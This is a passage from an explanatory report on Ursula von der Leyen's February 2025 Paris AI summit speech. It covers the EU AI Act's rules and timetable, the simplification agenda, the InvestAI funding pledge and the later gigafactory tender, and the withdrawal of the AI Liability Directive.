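# Von der Leyen's 2025 Paris speech on AI Act safety rules and cutting red tape

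## The AI Act and the Paris summit in February 2025

On 11 February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris on artificial intelligence. The Commission is the European Union's executive, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. In her speech she defended the EU's new AI law as a single set of safety rules, promised to cut red tape, and announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Some commentators took the speech as a sign that the EU was softening its policy. Here, softening means that lawmakers remove, narrow or delay a legal duty, or weaken its enforcement, not just that officials take a friendlier tone towards industry. Judging whether the commentators were right therefore starts with the duties that existed on the day she spoke.

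### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and other non-binding texts, but the EU chose binding rules, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but nearly all of its duties applied only from later dates.

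A public guide to the law, the European Commission's *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. At the top are practices that the Act forbids outright. There were eight of these in February 2025:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
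- recognising emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by biometric data to infer protected characteristics
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places

Several of the bans have exceptions. For instance, police may use live facial recognition in a few serious situations. In 2026, the EU added a ninth ban, on "nudification" apps and similar systems.

High-risk systems are one level down, and the Act permits them under strict duties. A system can be high-risk because of its use, and the Act's list of such uses includes scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. In either case, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make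 human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

Below that, the duties are mainly about openness. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Most AI falls into neither group and carries no new duties of this kind.

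The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, because nobody can say in advance how they will be used. All providers of these models must meet some transparency requirements and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risks", must also assess and reduce those risks.

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the AI Act's bans, high-risk rules and transparency duties, while the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

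The original timetable is in the Act's last article, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces:

| Part of the Act | Main enforcer | Original start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | National authorities | 2 February 2025 (fines from 2 August 2025) |
| General-purpose models | Commission | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems, listed uses | National authorities | 2 August 2026 |
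| Transparency duties | National authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | National authorities | 2 August 2027 |

The high-risk dates did not survive: the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later postponed them.

On 11 February 2025, the AI Act's bans had applied for nine days. The only other provisions that applied were the Act's definitions and a general duty on companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it. The chapter on penalties would not apply for almost six months, so no authority could yet fine anyone under the Act, even for a banned practice. The duties concerning high-risk AI did not yet apply either.

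Much of the detail was also still unwritten. The Commission had published guidelines on the bans only the week before. The code of practice for general-purpose models, meant to show providers how to comply, was still being drafted with more than 1,000 participants from industry, academia and civil society, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* (2025). The code could spell out existing obligations but not add to them. Still, a good deal of what the Act would require in practice depended on texts like this one, so a promise to implement the law gently could have a practical effect without any change to the law.

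### The simplification agenda

Pressure to lighten EU rules had been building for months. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. According to *The competitiveness of the EU's small and medium-sized enterprises*, a document from the EESC (an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other groups), Draghi described the regulatory burden as heavy and growing, and found that EU companies faced tougher rules than their Chinese and American competitors. The EESC document also cites a European Investment Bank survey in which 61% of companies saw excessive regulation as a major long-term barrier to investment. Draghi praised the aims of the AI Act and of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but warned that their complexity and overlaps could hold back European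 AI companies.

The Commission answered on 29 January 2025 with the Competitiveness Compass, its economic plan for the five-year term. The Compass set a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones. The Commission calls this simplification, but critics often call it deregulation, the word Hodgson (2025) used in *Commission plans to set up anti-red tape brigade* on the day the Compass appeared. Hodgson had seen an early draft of a follow-up paper, which included plans for a Simplification Advisory Group, and judged the Compass to be only a first step.

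Formally, the two words mean different things. The targets are for administrative costs, and a company can in principle keep the same duty with fewer forms to fill in. The distinction is harder to draw for the AI Act, because documentation, logs and assessments make up a large share of the duties of providers of high-risk systems. Cutting enough of that paperwork would also reduce the duties themselves. In January 2025 this was still hypothetical, as the first package on the Commission's schedule concerned sustainability reporting, not AI.

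### From safety to "action"

The Paris summit was the third in a series. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. Both were largely about the risks of advanced AI. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change of name from "safety" to "action" as a change of subject to adoption, investment and opportunity, which the French hosts wanted to discuss. The hosts also wanted a much bigger event. Paris drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, while Bletchley was capped at 100 people from about 30 countries.

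At the Paris summit, discussion of AI safety shifted mostly to the roughly 100 side events. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, spoke at many of them. He had coordinated the first *International AI Safety Report*, which came out about a week before the summit. Some of the side events dealt with loss of human control over AI. CSIS found that the theme was much less prominent in the leaders' speeches.

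On Monday 10 February, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised: "We will simplify." Duball's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit* also quotes him as saying that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world" at both national and European level. He presented about €109 billion in investment commitments for France and promised a "Notre Dame" approach, named after the cathedral that France rebuilt within five years of the 2019 fire. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reports that he meant to apply this approach to data centres and market authorisations, so he was partly talking about faster permits. In these remarks he did not name a provision of the AI Act that he wanted to change. He could not have changed one alone, since amending the Act takes a Commission proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

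Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke for it that day. She agreed with industry that "we have too much overlapping regulation" and promised to cut red tape and administrative burdens, Computer Weekly reports. Eunews (2025) quotes her as saying that the Commission would implement the AI Act in a "very innovation-friendly" manner. Her programme for the same day included a panel on "trustworthy AI governance" and the code of practice. She probably saw no conflict between promising industry an easier time and promoting the rules within a few hours. But her remarks matter for dating any change, because she publicly tied the AI Act to the simplification agenda a day before von der Leyen spoke.

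Von der Leyen spent Monday in Paris too. The European Commission's *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné* (2025), a notice issued the Friday before, lists a meeting with European leaders and chief executives at the Élysée Palace, followed by dinner with Macron and other leaders. Her speech was scheduled for the closing session on Tuesday morning.

### Vance's speech

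Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India and co-host of the summit, spoke shortly before her on Tuesday and called for collective, global efforts on governance and standards. JD Vance, the US vice-president, spoke next, on his first foreign trip in office. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The second of his four points was that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He added that he was pleased to see a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the conference's conversations.

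He argued that large, established companies are often the ones asking for safety rules, and that governments should ask whether such rules serve the public or the incumbents. He also came close to making a threat, saying that the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that".

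Accounts differ on which EU laws Vance attacked. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, lists the AI Act among them, while Duball reports that Vance never mentioned it. The full transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), confirms Duball's account, as the words "AI Act" do not appear in it. The two EU laws Vance named were the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and which he accused of policing "so-called misinformation", and the GDPR, which he said burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs. His general warning about regulating the AI sector plainly applies to the AI Act too, but he made no specific demand about the Act to the EU in the speech, so von der Leyen, who spoke right after him, had none to answer.

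Vance did not stay for von der Leyen's speech. CSIS saw his exit as a symbol of how far apart the two sides were on AI policy, but also found it a little odd because her speech shared much of the optimism of his. Hallam (2025) reports in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that Vance held separate talks with von der Leyen and Macron on the sidelines, which also makes his exit look less significant.

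In closing the summit, Macron again favoured less red tape, but he put more weight on the need for rules than he had on Monday. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes him as saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." He also argued that without trust people would reject the technology.

### The summit statement

The summit's formal outcome was a short, non-binding *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. It lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, sustainability, and AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation on safety, but only notes the voluntary commitments made there. The concrete measures were modest: a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories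 to study its effect on jobs.

Published counts of the signatories vary. CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs, and the BBC gives 60 countries. The official text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists 60 names: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China signed, and so did all 27 EU member states. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every member state's delegation had voted in favour of endorsing the statement by the evening of 6 February, before the summit opened.

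The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit statement. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it, and thought it avoided harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. A minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with.

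Washington gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS says the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Other coverage reasonably inferred the reasons from Vance's speech, though he never mentioned the statement in it.

Some of the sharpest critics wanted the statement to go further. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the statement vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Signing had no legal consequences for the EU and did not change the AI Act.

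## The speech: its wording on safety rules and red tape, and the InvestAI pledge

Von der Leyen spoke for a little under 12 minutes. The European Commission (2025) put a video of the speech on its audiovisual website and published a written text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), numbered SPEECH/25/471. The text is marked "Check against delivery", a standard warning that the speaker may have departed from it, and she did so in small ways. Reuters' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit* includes a remark about start-ups training their models on public supercomputers that is not in the written text, but its version of the promise on red tape differs by only a few words.

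### The passage on the AI Act

The written text has about 1,100 words, mostly about computing power, investment and the use of AI in industry. Von der Leyen first argued that the global AI race was "far from over" and that Europe had its own brand of AI, based on industrial uses, cooperation and open source. She then described AI factories, which give start-ups and scientists access to public supercomputers, and the much larger gigafactories, which she compared to CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. The passage on the AI Act, five sentences and about 70 words long, ends the paragraph on gigafactories. It comes just after a promise that industries could pool their data in the gigafactories in a "safe space", and just before a paragraph about money.

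Straight after her remarks on shared data, von der Leyen begins the passage with "And AI needs the confidence of people and has to be safe." She presents safety as a condition for people to trust and use AI.

In the next sentence, which commentators quote most, she said the purpose of the AI Act is "to provide for one single set of safety rules across the European Union", for 450 million people, "instead of 27 different national regulations".

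Von der Leyen's summary of the law is accurate but incomplete. Under Article 1, the AI Act is meant to improve the internal market, promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, support innovation, and protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. She mentioned the single market and safety, but the phrase "fundamental rights" appears nowhere in the speech. Yet much of the Act is not about safety in the ordinary sense. For example, the ban on social scoring and the duties for systems that sort CVs mainly protect people from unfair treatment. She was probably being brief for an audience full of investors and chief executives, and nothing in the speech suggests that she wanted to remove the protection of rights.

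The "27 different national regulations" were hypothetical, since in February 2025 the EU did not have 27 national AI laws for the Act to replace. According to the Act's preamble, some member states had explored rules of their own, and EU lawmakers feared that diverging rules would split the market. A single law saves companies work compared with 27 conflicting ones, but it adds work compared with before the Act, when companies mostly had no AI-specific law to follow. By choosing the first comparison, von der Leyen could present the AI Act as a simplification in itself, which makes her move from safety rules to red tape two sentences later less abrupt than it may look.

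National authorities enforce much of the Act, and each member state sets its own penalties within the Act's maximums. Member states may also pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification and laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. A company that sells a high-risk system across the EU therefore has one main text to read but may have to deal with several authorities.

"And safety is in the interest of business", she continued. She gave no evidence for this, but her earlier remarks imply that people and companies are slower to adopt technology they do not trust. The line contrasts with Vance's warning minutes earlier about excessive regulation, but it is in the prepared text, so she probably did not write it as a reply to him.

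Von der Leyen ended the passage with the concession, saying "At the same time, I know, we have to make it easier" and then "we have to cut red tape. And we will." She did not name any article, duty or date in the AI Act that she wanted to change. The word "it" is also ambiguous. It directly follows a sentence about business, so it could mean complying with the Act or doing business in Europe generally.

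### Counting words

Some coverage took the speech's vocabulary as evidence of a change. Birchard (2025), in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure*, wrote for the German broadcaster DW that von der Leyen used the words "rules" and "regulations" only once, and that her talking points were "innovation" and "investment" instead. In the written text, each of the first two words does appear once, both in the sentence about the purpose of the Act.

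The speech uses "safe" three times and "safety" four times. Of those seven uses, one refers to the "safe space" for data, three are about the summits and their achievements, and three are in the passage on the Act. "Innovation" appears three times, as does "investment" if the plural is included. By this measure, von der Leyen mentioned safety at least as often as either of the talking points Birchard identified. Birchard is still right about the speech's emphasis, because whole paragraphs are about computing and capital and only a few sentences are about the law. Word counts are weak evidence either way, and without an earlier speech to a similar audience for comparison, they cannot show that her position had changed.

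The day before, von der Leyen had addressed European leaders and chief executives at a working meeting of the summit. The text of those remarks, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*, covers start-ups, industrial data and gigafactories, but does not mention the AI Act or promise to cut red tape. If she had wanted to offer industry a lighter AI Act, this would have been an obvious occasion, although she may have said more in private. The omission also means that her defence of the Act on Tuesday was not just part of a standard speech she gave at every stop.

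### Altered and shortened versions

Several versions of the passage are in circulation. AI News' *Ursula von der Leyen* (2025) quotes her as saying, "The AI Act [will] provide one single set of safety rules". The bracketed "will" is an editor's insertion, and it affects the meaning. Von der Leyen was stating the purpose of a law already in force, and the altered version turns this into a prediction. It also removes the link to the previous sentence, in which she said that AI has to be safe. Meer's *Europe's strategic push for leadership in the AI race* puts reworded sentences from the opening of the speech in quotation marks without marking the changes. For instance, her "third Summit on AI safety" becomes the "third AI safety summit".

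Selective quotation probably matters more than these changes, because it could give readers of different reports quite different impressions of how she had balanced safety rules and cutting red tape. Reuters included her statement that AI has to be safe and her promise on red tape, but left out the sentence about the AI Act, so readers of its list cannot tell that the promise followed a defence of that law. AI News kept the sentence about the Act but dropped the one about business interests. An AFP report in Fortune, *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025), quoted both the line on business and the concession, and described the passage as a defence of the Act, but did not quote the "single set" of rules.

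### What "red tape" could mean

Von der Leyen had used the phrase before in connection with AI. In a video message to an Italian conference, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the event 'Simplification Regulation'*, she said that Europe had to make it easier to do business and to adopt new technologies, and that this meant "cutting red tape" first. She then explained what she had in mind, which was the EU's commitment to reduce reporting obligations by at least 25%. The Competitiveness Compass had a similar target. So the most natural reading of her promise in Paris is that she meant paperwork. But she did not say so this time, and applied to the AI Act the phrase could cover at least four things:

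- Guidance. The Commission can explain the law better without changing it. In October 2025 it launched an AI Act Service Desk and a Compliance Checker, as Virkkunen announced in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, to help companies understand their duties.
- Paperwork. The AI Act already allowed small companies to supply their technical documentation in a simplified form, which the Commission had to draw up. Going much beyond this would take an amendment.
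- Deadlines. Lawmakers could postpone the date from which a duty applies. The duty itself would survive, but until then nobody would have to comply with it.
- Substantive duties. Lawmakers could shorten the list of high-risk uses, for example, or drop a requirement altogether.

Postponing or removing a duty clearly softens the rules, while issuing guidance does not, because guidance leaves every duty in place. Cutting paperwork is harder to judge, since an authority may need a company's records to find out whether a system is safe.

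The promise fits all four, so it does not show which one von der Leyen intended. Later uses of the same vocabulary do not clarify this either. When the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, it described them as a way to simplify rules, cut compliance costs and give businesses more legal certainty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. That description could apply to shortening a form or to postponing a duty.

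### What the €200 billion was made of

The €200 billion InvestAI pledge got more attention than the AI Act. Large investment figures were common at the time. Kroet (2025) noted in *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment* that Macron had just compared France's €109 billion with Stargate, an American project to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

Von der Leyen welcomed €150 billion in pledges from the European AI Champions Initiative and said that InvestAI could "top up by EUR 50 billion". She described the total of €200 billion as what "we aim to mobilise".

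Private money made up €150 billion of the InvestAI pledge, or three-quarters of it, and others had announced that money the day before. More than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral AI, backed the Champions Initiative, but the AFP report describes the €150 billion as money that international investors had "earmarked" for AI-related opportunities in Europe over five years. Investors who earmark money this way have not yet chosen projects and may never find suitable ones. It is also unclear how much of the money would have gone into European AI anyway.

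The €50 billion was to come from the EU side, but neither the speech nor the Commission's announcement, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), itemised it. The announcement put the fund for four gigafactories, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, at €20 billion, a figure von der Leyen had left out of her speech. The Commission planned a "layered" fund, in which investors would take different levels of risk and the EU budget would absorb some of the other investors' risk. The first EU money would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, Digital Europe and InvestEU, and member states could add some of their regional development funds.

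The €200 billion that InvestAI aims to "mobilise" includes both public support and the money that support is expected to attract. The Commission did not announce an increase in the EU budget that day, and it could not have made one alone, because the budget needs the agreement of the member states and the European Parliament. Headlines about the EU investing €200 billion were wrong if readers took them to mean public spending.

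Von der Leyen said that the EU had "set up a record of 12" of the smaller AI factories and was investing €10 billion in them, adding, "This is not a promise". At the time, the Commission had announced only seven and said that the next five would follow soon. By July 2026 there were 19, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC JU is the body through which the EU and participating countries run their joint supercomputing projects.

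### From the pledge to the 2026 tender

The gigafactories took longer, despite strong early interest from companies. An informal call in 2025 drew 76 responses covering 60 sites in 16 member states. The companies said they were together ready to invest more than €230 billion, but Virkkunen cautioned that not all of the proposals would materialise, as Newswav's *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says* reports. By December 2025, ERA Portal Austria (2025) was describing InvestAI as a €20 billion facility for up to five gigafactories, without mentioning the €200 billion.

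EuroHPC JU also needed new legal powers. Regulation (EU) 2026/150, which came into force in January 2026, extended its mandate to gigafactories. According to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the digital policy think tank Open Future, the regulation allows the EU and participating states to help pay for the computing equipment or guarantee to buy computing time once a site is running.

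In the tender it opened on 30 July 2026, EuroHPC JU chose to buy computing time, whereas the fund described in Paris was to use grants and equity. Companies must now finance construction themselves, but they can rely on public authorities as customers later. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match them.

The tender is for up to seven sites in two groups, called lots. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives the maximum EU contribution for each project:

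| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per project, phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase two | €400 million | €800 million |
| EU total for the lot | €2 billion | €3 billion |

The EU would contribute €5 billion in total if all seven projects go ahead. Matching money from member states would bring the public share to about €10 billion, and the organisers hope for at least €20 billion more from private investors.

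Only phase one has secure EU funding, €1 billion that Open Future describes as committed under the EU's 2021–2027 budget. The other €4 billion depends on the next long-term budget, which the member states were still negotiating. A senior Commission official told Bertuzzi, "We cannot pre-empt the decisions" (*EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*). Bertuzzi concludes that the Commission gradually scaled back its financial commitments after appearing to promise a €20 billion fund. This seems fair, although the Commission had said from the start that other investors would contribute to that fund.

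The following table separates the sums that reports most often run together. They overlap, so they should not be added up.

| Sum | What it refers to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | Total for InvestAI | Target for public and private money |
| €150 billion | European AI Champions Initiative | Private pledges over five years |
| €50 billion | The EU's "top up" | Target, not itemised when announced |
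| €20 billion | Original gigafactory fund | Planned, with first EU money from existing programmes |
| About €10 billion | Public share of the 2026 tender | Mostly dependent on future budgets |
| About €1 billion | EU share of the tender's first phase | Committed under the current budget |

The €1 billion is about 3% of the roughly €30 billion the tender is meant to attract. Comparing it with the full €200 billion would be misleading because InvestAI was supposed to cover more than gigafactories.

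The 2025 figure of at least 100,000 advanced chips per gigafactory is now the minimum only for the three larger projects. The other four can start with 25,000 and need at least 75,000 in phase two, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, instead reports a minimum of 100,000 for all seven.

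In Paris, von der Leyen said every company should have access to computing power, "not only the big players". Open Future points out that the tender lets the largest global cloud companies act as anchor customers, because European demand may be too small at first to make the sites profitable. Bidders that rely on a few big customers must explain how they will find others over time.

The published description of the tender mentions no lighter regulation for companies that use the sites. Agence Europe reports that the technologies developed there are to comply with EU standards "on data protection, safety, security, and ethics". InvestAI offered money and computing power but did not change companies' duties under the AI Act.

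The timetable for the AI gigafactory tender has slipped repeatedly. EuroHPC JU had planned the tender for "February 2026 or later", according to its *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, and then set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that it did so because no bids had arrived, but the original deadline was still three weeks away, and bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. At least one Spanish project was still preparing in mid-November, when the Catalan government approved the sale of land for a site in Móra la Nova, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026).

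On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline again, but only for the four smaller projects, which now have until 4 February 2027. It said in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit their share of the money. Bidding for the three larger projects, which involve Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and to have the first sites running within 18 months of signing the contracts, though the smaller projects will probably take longer because their bids are not due until February.

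## How the speech was read, and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

Commentators who saw a softer EU line in Paris relied mostly on the investment announcements and on other people's remarks there. Few discussed von der Leyen's five sentences on the AI Act. The best evidence for their view came that evening, when the Commission published its plans for the year and proposed to drop a separate draft law, the AI Liability Directive.

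### Readings of the speech

Mark Scott made the boldest claim, writing in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) that EU leaders had made competition, "and not safety", their major focus. The paper was published by DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Scott cited Macron's promise to simplify, the new money for AI, and a remark by von der Leyen about leading the race in industrial uses of AI. He did not mention what she said about the AI Act. He also described the €50 billion as public funding, and wrote that the Act bans certain "high-risk" uses, when it permits high-risk systems under strict duties. These errors do not invalidate his point about priorities, since she did spend most of the speech on computing power and investment. But this is evidence about her emphasis and about events around the speech, and "not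 safety" is hard to reconcile with her statement that AI has to be safe.

Writing for the Italian outlet Eunews, Bortoletto (2025) went further on foreign policy, claiming in the introduction to *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence* that "Brussels appeared to align with Washington". He summarised most of her speech, including the promise of less bureaucracy, but left out her defence of the AI Act. His case for alignment rests mainly on what other speakers said, especially Macron and Virkkunen. Virkkunen's promise of "innovation-friendly" implementation is decent evidence, because she spoke for the Commission and was talking about the AI Act. It shows that both sides wanted lighter rules, but not that they agreed on safety, which Vance had said he was not there to discuss and which von der Leyen called good for business.

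Writing for DW, Birchard made the narrower claim that the EU, known for policing big tech, now wanted an "industry-friendly makeover". This reading is based on von der Leyen's emphasis, which supports it fairly well, although the word counts do not. However, the EU could change its image without changing the law.

Birchard also interviewed Carla Hustedt of the Mercator Foundation, who feared that an "anti-regulation narrative" would lead to "us not taking implementation seriously". Hustedt welcomed the investment and thought the existing rules were good, but she was concerned about enforcement, which could weaken without any amendment to the Act. Weaker enforcement would count fully as softening the Act, but nobody could test her prediction in February 2025 because no authority could yet fine anyone under it.

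Von der Leyen's words best support the opposite reading, that the speech mostly continued existing policy. She defended the AI Act by name and identified no duty she wanted to remove. Her promise to cut red tape also followed earlier commitments. *2025 Commission work programme*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2025), traces the simplification agenda back to March 2023, when the Commission set a target of cutting companies' reporting requirements by 25% "without undermining the related policy objectives". In her July 2024 programme for a second term, von der Leyen promised to make business "easier and faster", which is close to what she said in Paris.

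Although the policy's direction was largely unchanged, its scale had grown. The 25% target originally covered reporting costs, but by 2025 it covered all recurring administrative costs.

Duball, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, came closest to predicting what happened next. He noted that a full reassessment of EU rules was "not yet on the table", but thought the Commission might slow down on new ones. He cited a Politico report that the Commission's work programme would drop some long-debated digital proposals, including one on electronic privacy.

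### What the directive would have done

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. The AI Act is mainly meant to prevent harm, and its fines do not go to victims. Victims who want compensation usually have to sue under national law and prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused them damage. Proving causation can be very difficult with AI because the victim cannot see how the system works and the company may treat its documentation as a trade secret.

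Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), explains the two main remedies in the proposal:

- Disclosure of evidence (Article 3). A court could order a company to hand over technical documentation about a high-risk system if the claimant showed that the claim was plausible. The claimant could ask for this even before suing. The court had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and take trade secrets into account.
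- A rebuttable presumption of causation (Article 4). If the claimant proved the other elements of the case, the court would presume that the fault had caused the harm. The company could still win by proving otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if proving causation was excessively difficult.

Suppose a company's AI system rejects a job applicant, who suspects illegal discrimination. Under the proposal, the applicant could have asked a court for the system's documentation. If the documents helped to prove that the company had broken its duties, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the rejection. The company might then have argued that the applicant lacked a qualification the job required.

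The proposal had weaknesses. Frattone points out that it used vague terms such as "plausibility" and left each member state to define fault. Its preamble also excluded damage "caused by a human assessment" when the AI had only given advice. If a manager had read the system's recommendation and then rejected the applicant, the company could have argued that the directive did not apply.

Opponents thought the directive unnecessary because the EU had just revised the Product Liability Directive to cover software. That law makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. But Frattone notes that it covers only personal injury, property damage and data loss, so it would do little for the job applicant. It therefore left a gap, although national courts could fill some of it.

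### The stated reason and the formal withdrawal

Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive* reports that the Commission published its work programme on the evening of 11 February. Some outlets give the date as 12 February, when the Commission presented it to the European Parliament. An annex listed 37 proposals for withdrawal, compared with six the year before. The Commission said it was dropping the AI Liability Directive because there was "no foreseeable agreement", and added that it would consider a new proposal or another approach. It gave the same basic reason for 22 of the 37 proposals and called the other 15 obsolete.

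The list was not final. *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the list, called it an invitation to debate and said that Parliament and the member states could persuade the Commission to keep a proposal. They had about six months to do so. A 2008 proposal on equal treatment was on the February list but not in the final notice, so the invitation seems to have been genuine.

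The European Commission approved the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive on 16 July 2025. The decision appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, in the Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

The Commission's forecast of "no foreseeable agreement" on the directive was reasonable, but it came before Parliament and the member states had properly tried to reach one. Lawmakers had suspended work on the directive until they finished the AI Act, and the Commission sent them an updated text only in July 2024. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the proposal, shows that Parliament planned to vote in February 2026 and that Poland, which was chairing the member states' meetings, wanted to continue. Support was weak, however. The member states had held only preliminary discussions, and Parliament's internal market committee called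 for rejection in May 2025.

Virkkunen also gave other reasons. In an interview with the Financial Times that Friday, she said the Commission was dropping the proposal in order to boost competitiveness by cutting red tape, according to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*, a repost of a TechCrunch story. Kroet's (2025) *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* reports that in April she told Parliament's legal affairs committee that member states would have applied a directive differently, and that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing more rules. These reasons are compatible with a lack of agreement, but they suggest that the Commission no longer much wanted the directive either.

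### Industry, consumer groups and MEPs

The withdrawal drew sharper responses than the speech. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, welcomed the withdrawal and asked the Commission to focus on simplifying existing rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Consumer groups had supported the directive. In April 2025 they and other civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen asking for new liability rules to fill "legal gaps".

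MEPs' views on the withdrawal did not strictly follow party lines. The directive's most prominent defender was Axel Voss, a German MEP from von der Leyen's own centre-right group, who led Parliament's work on it. He called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would leave companies facing 27 national legal systems. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, supported the Commission and said existing product liability and national laws were enough.

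Voss's objection is awkward for von der Leyen because she had praised the AI Act that morning for replacing "27 different national regulations" with one set of rules. Virkkunen replied that a directive would not have created uniform rules, which is partly right. Frattone agrees that companies would still have needed experts on each country's law. But this also supports the case for a stronger law. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, found the proposal too cautious and called for a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

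### Did American pressure cause the withdrawal?

Datta and Hartmann (2025) immediately made the connection in an article for Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, headlined *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*. They reported that the Commission had added the directive to the list of proposals to be withdrawn in the final version of its programme. They suggested the withdrawal could be a way to look open to investors and show goodwill to the new US administration.

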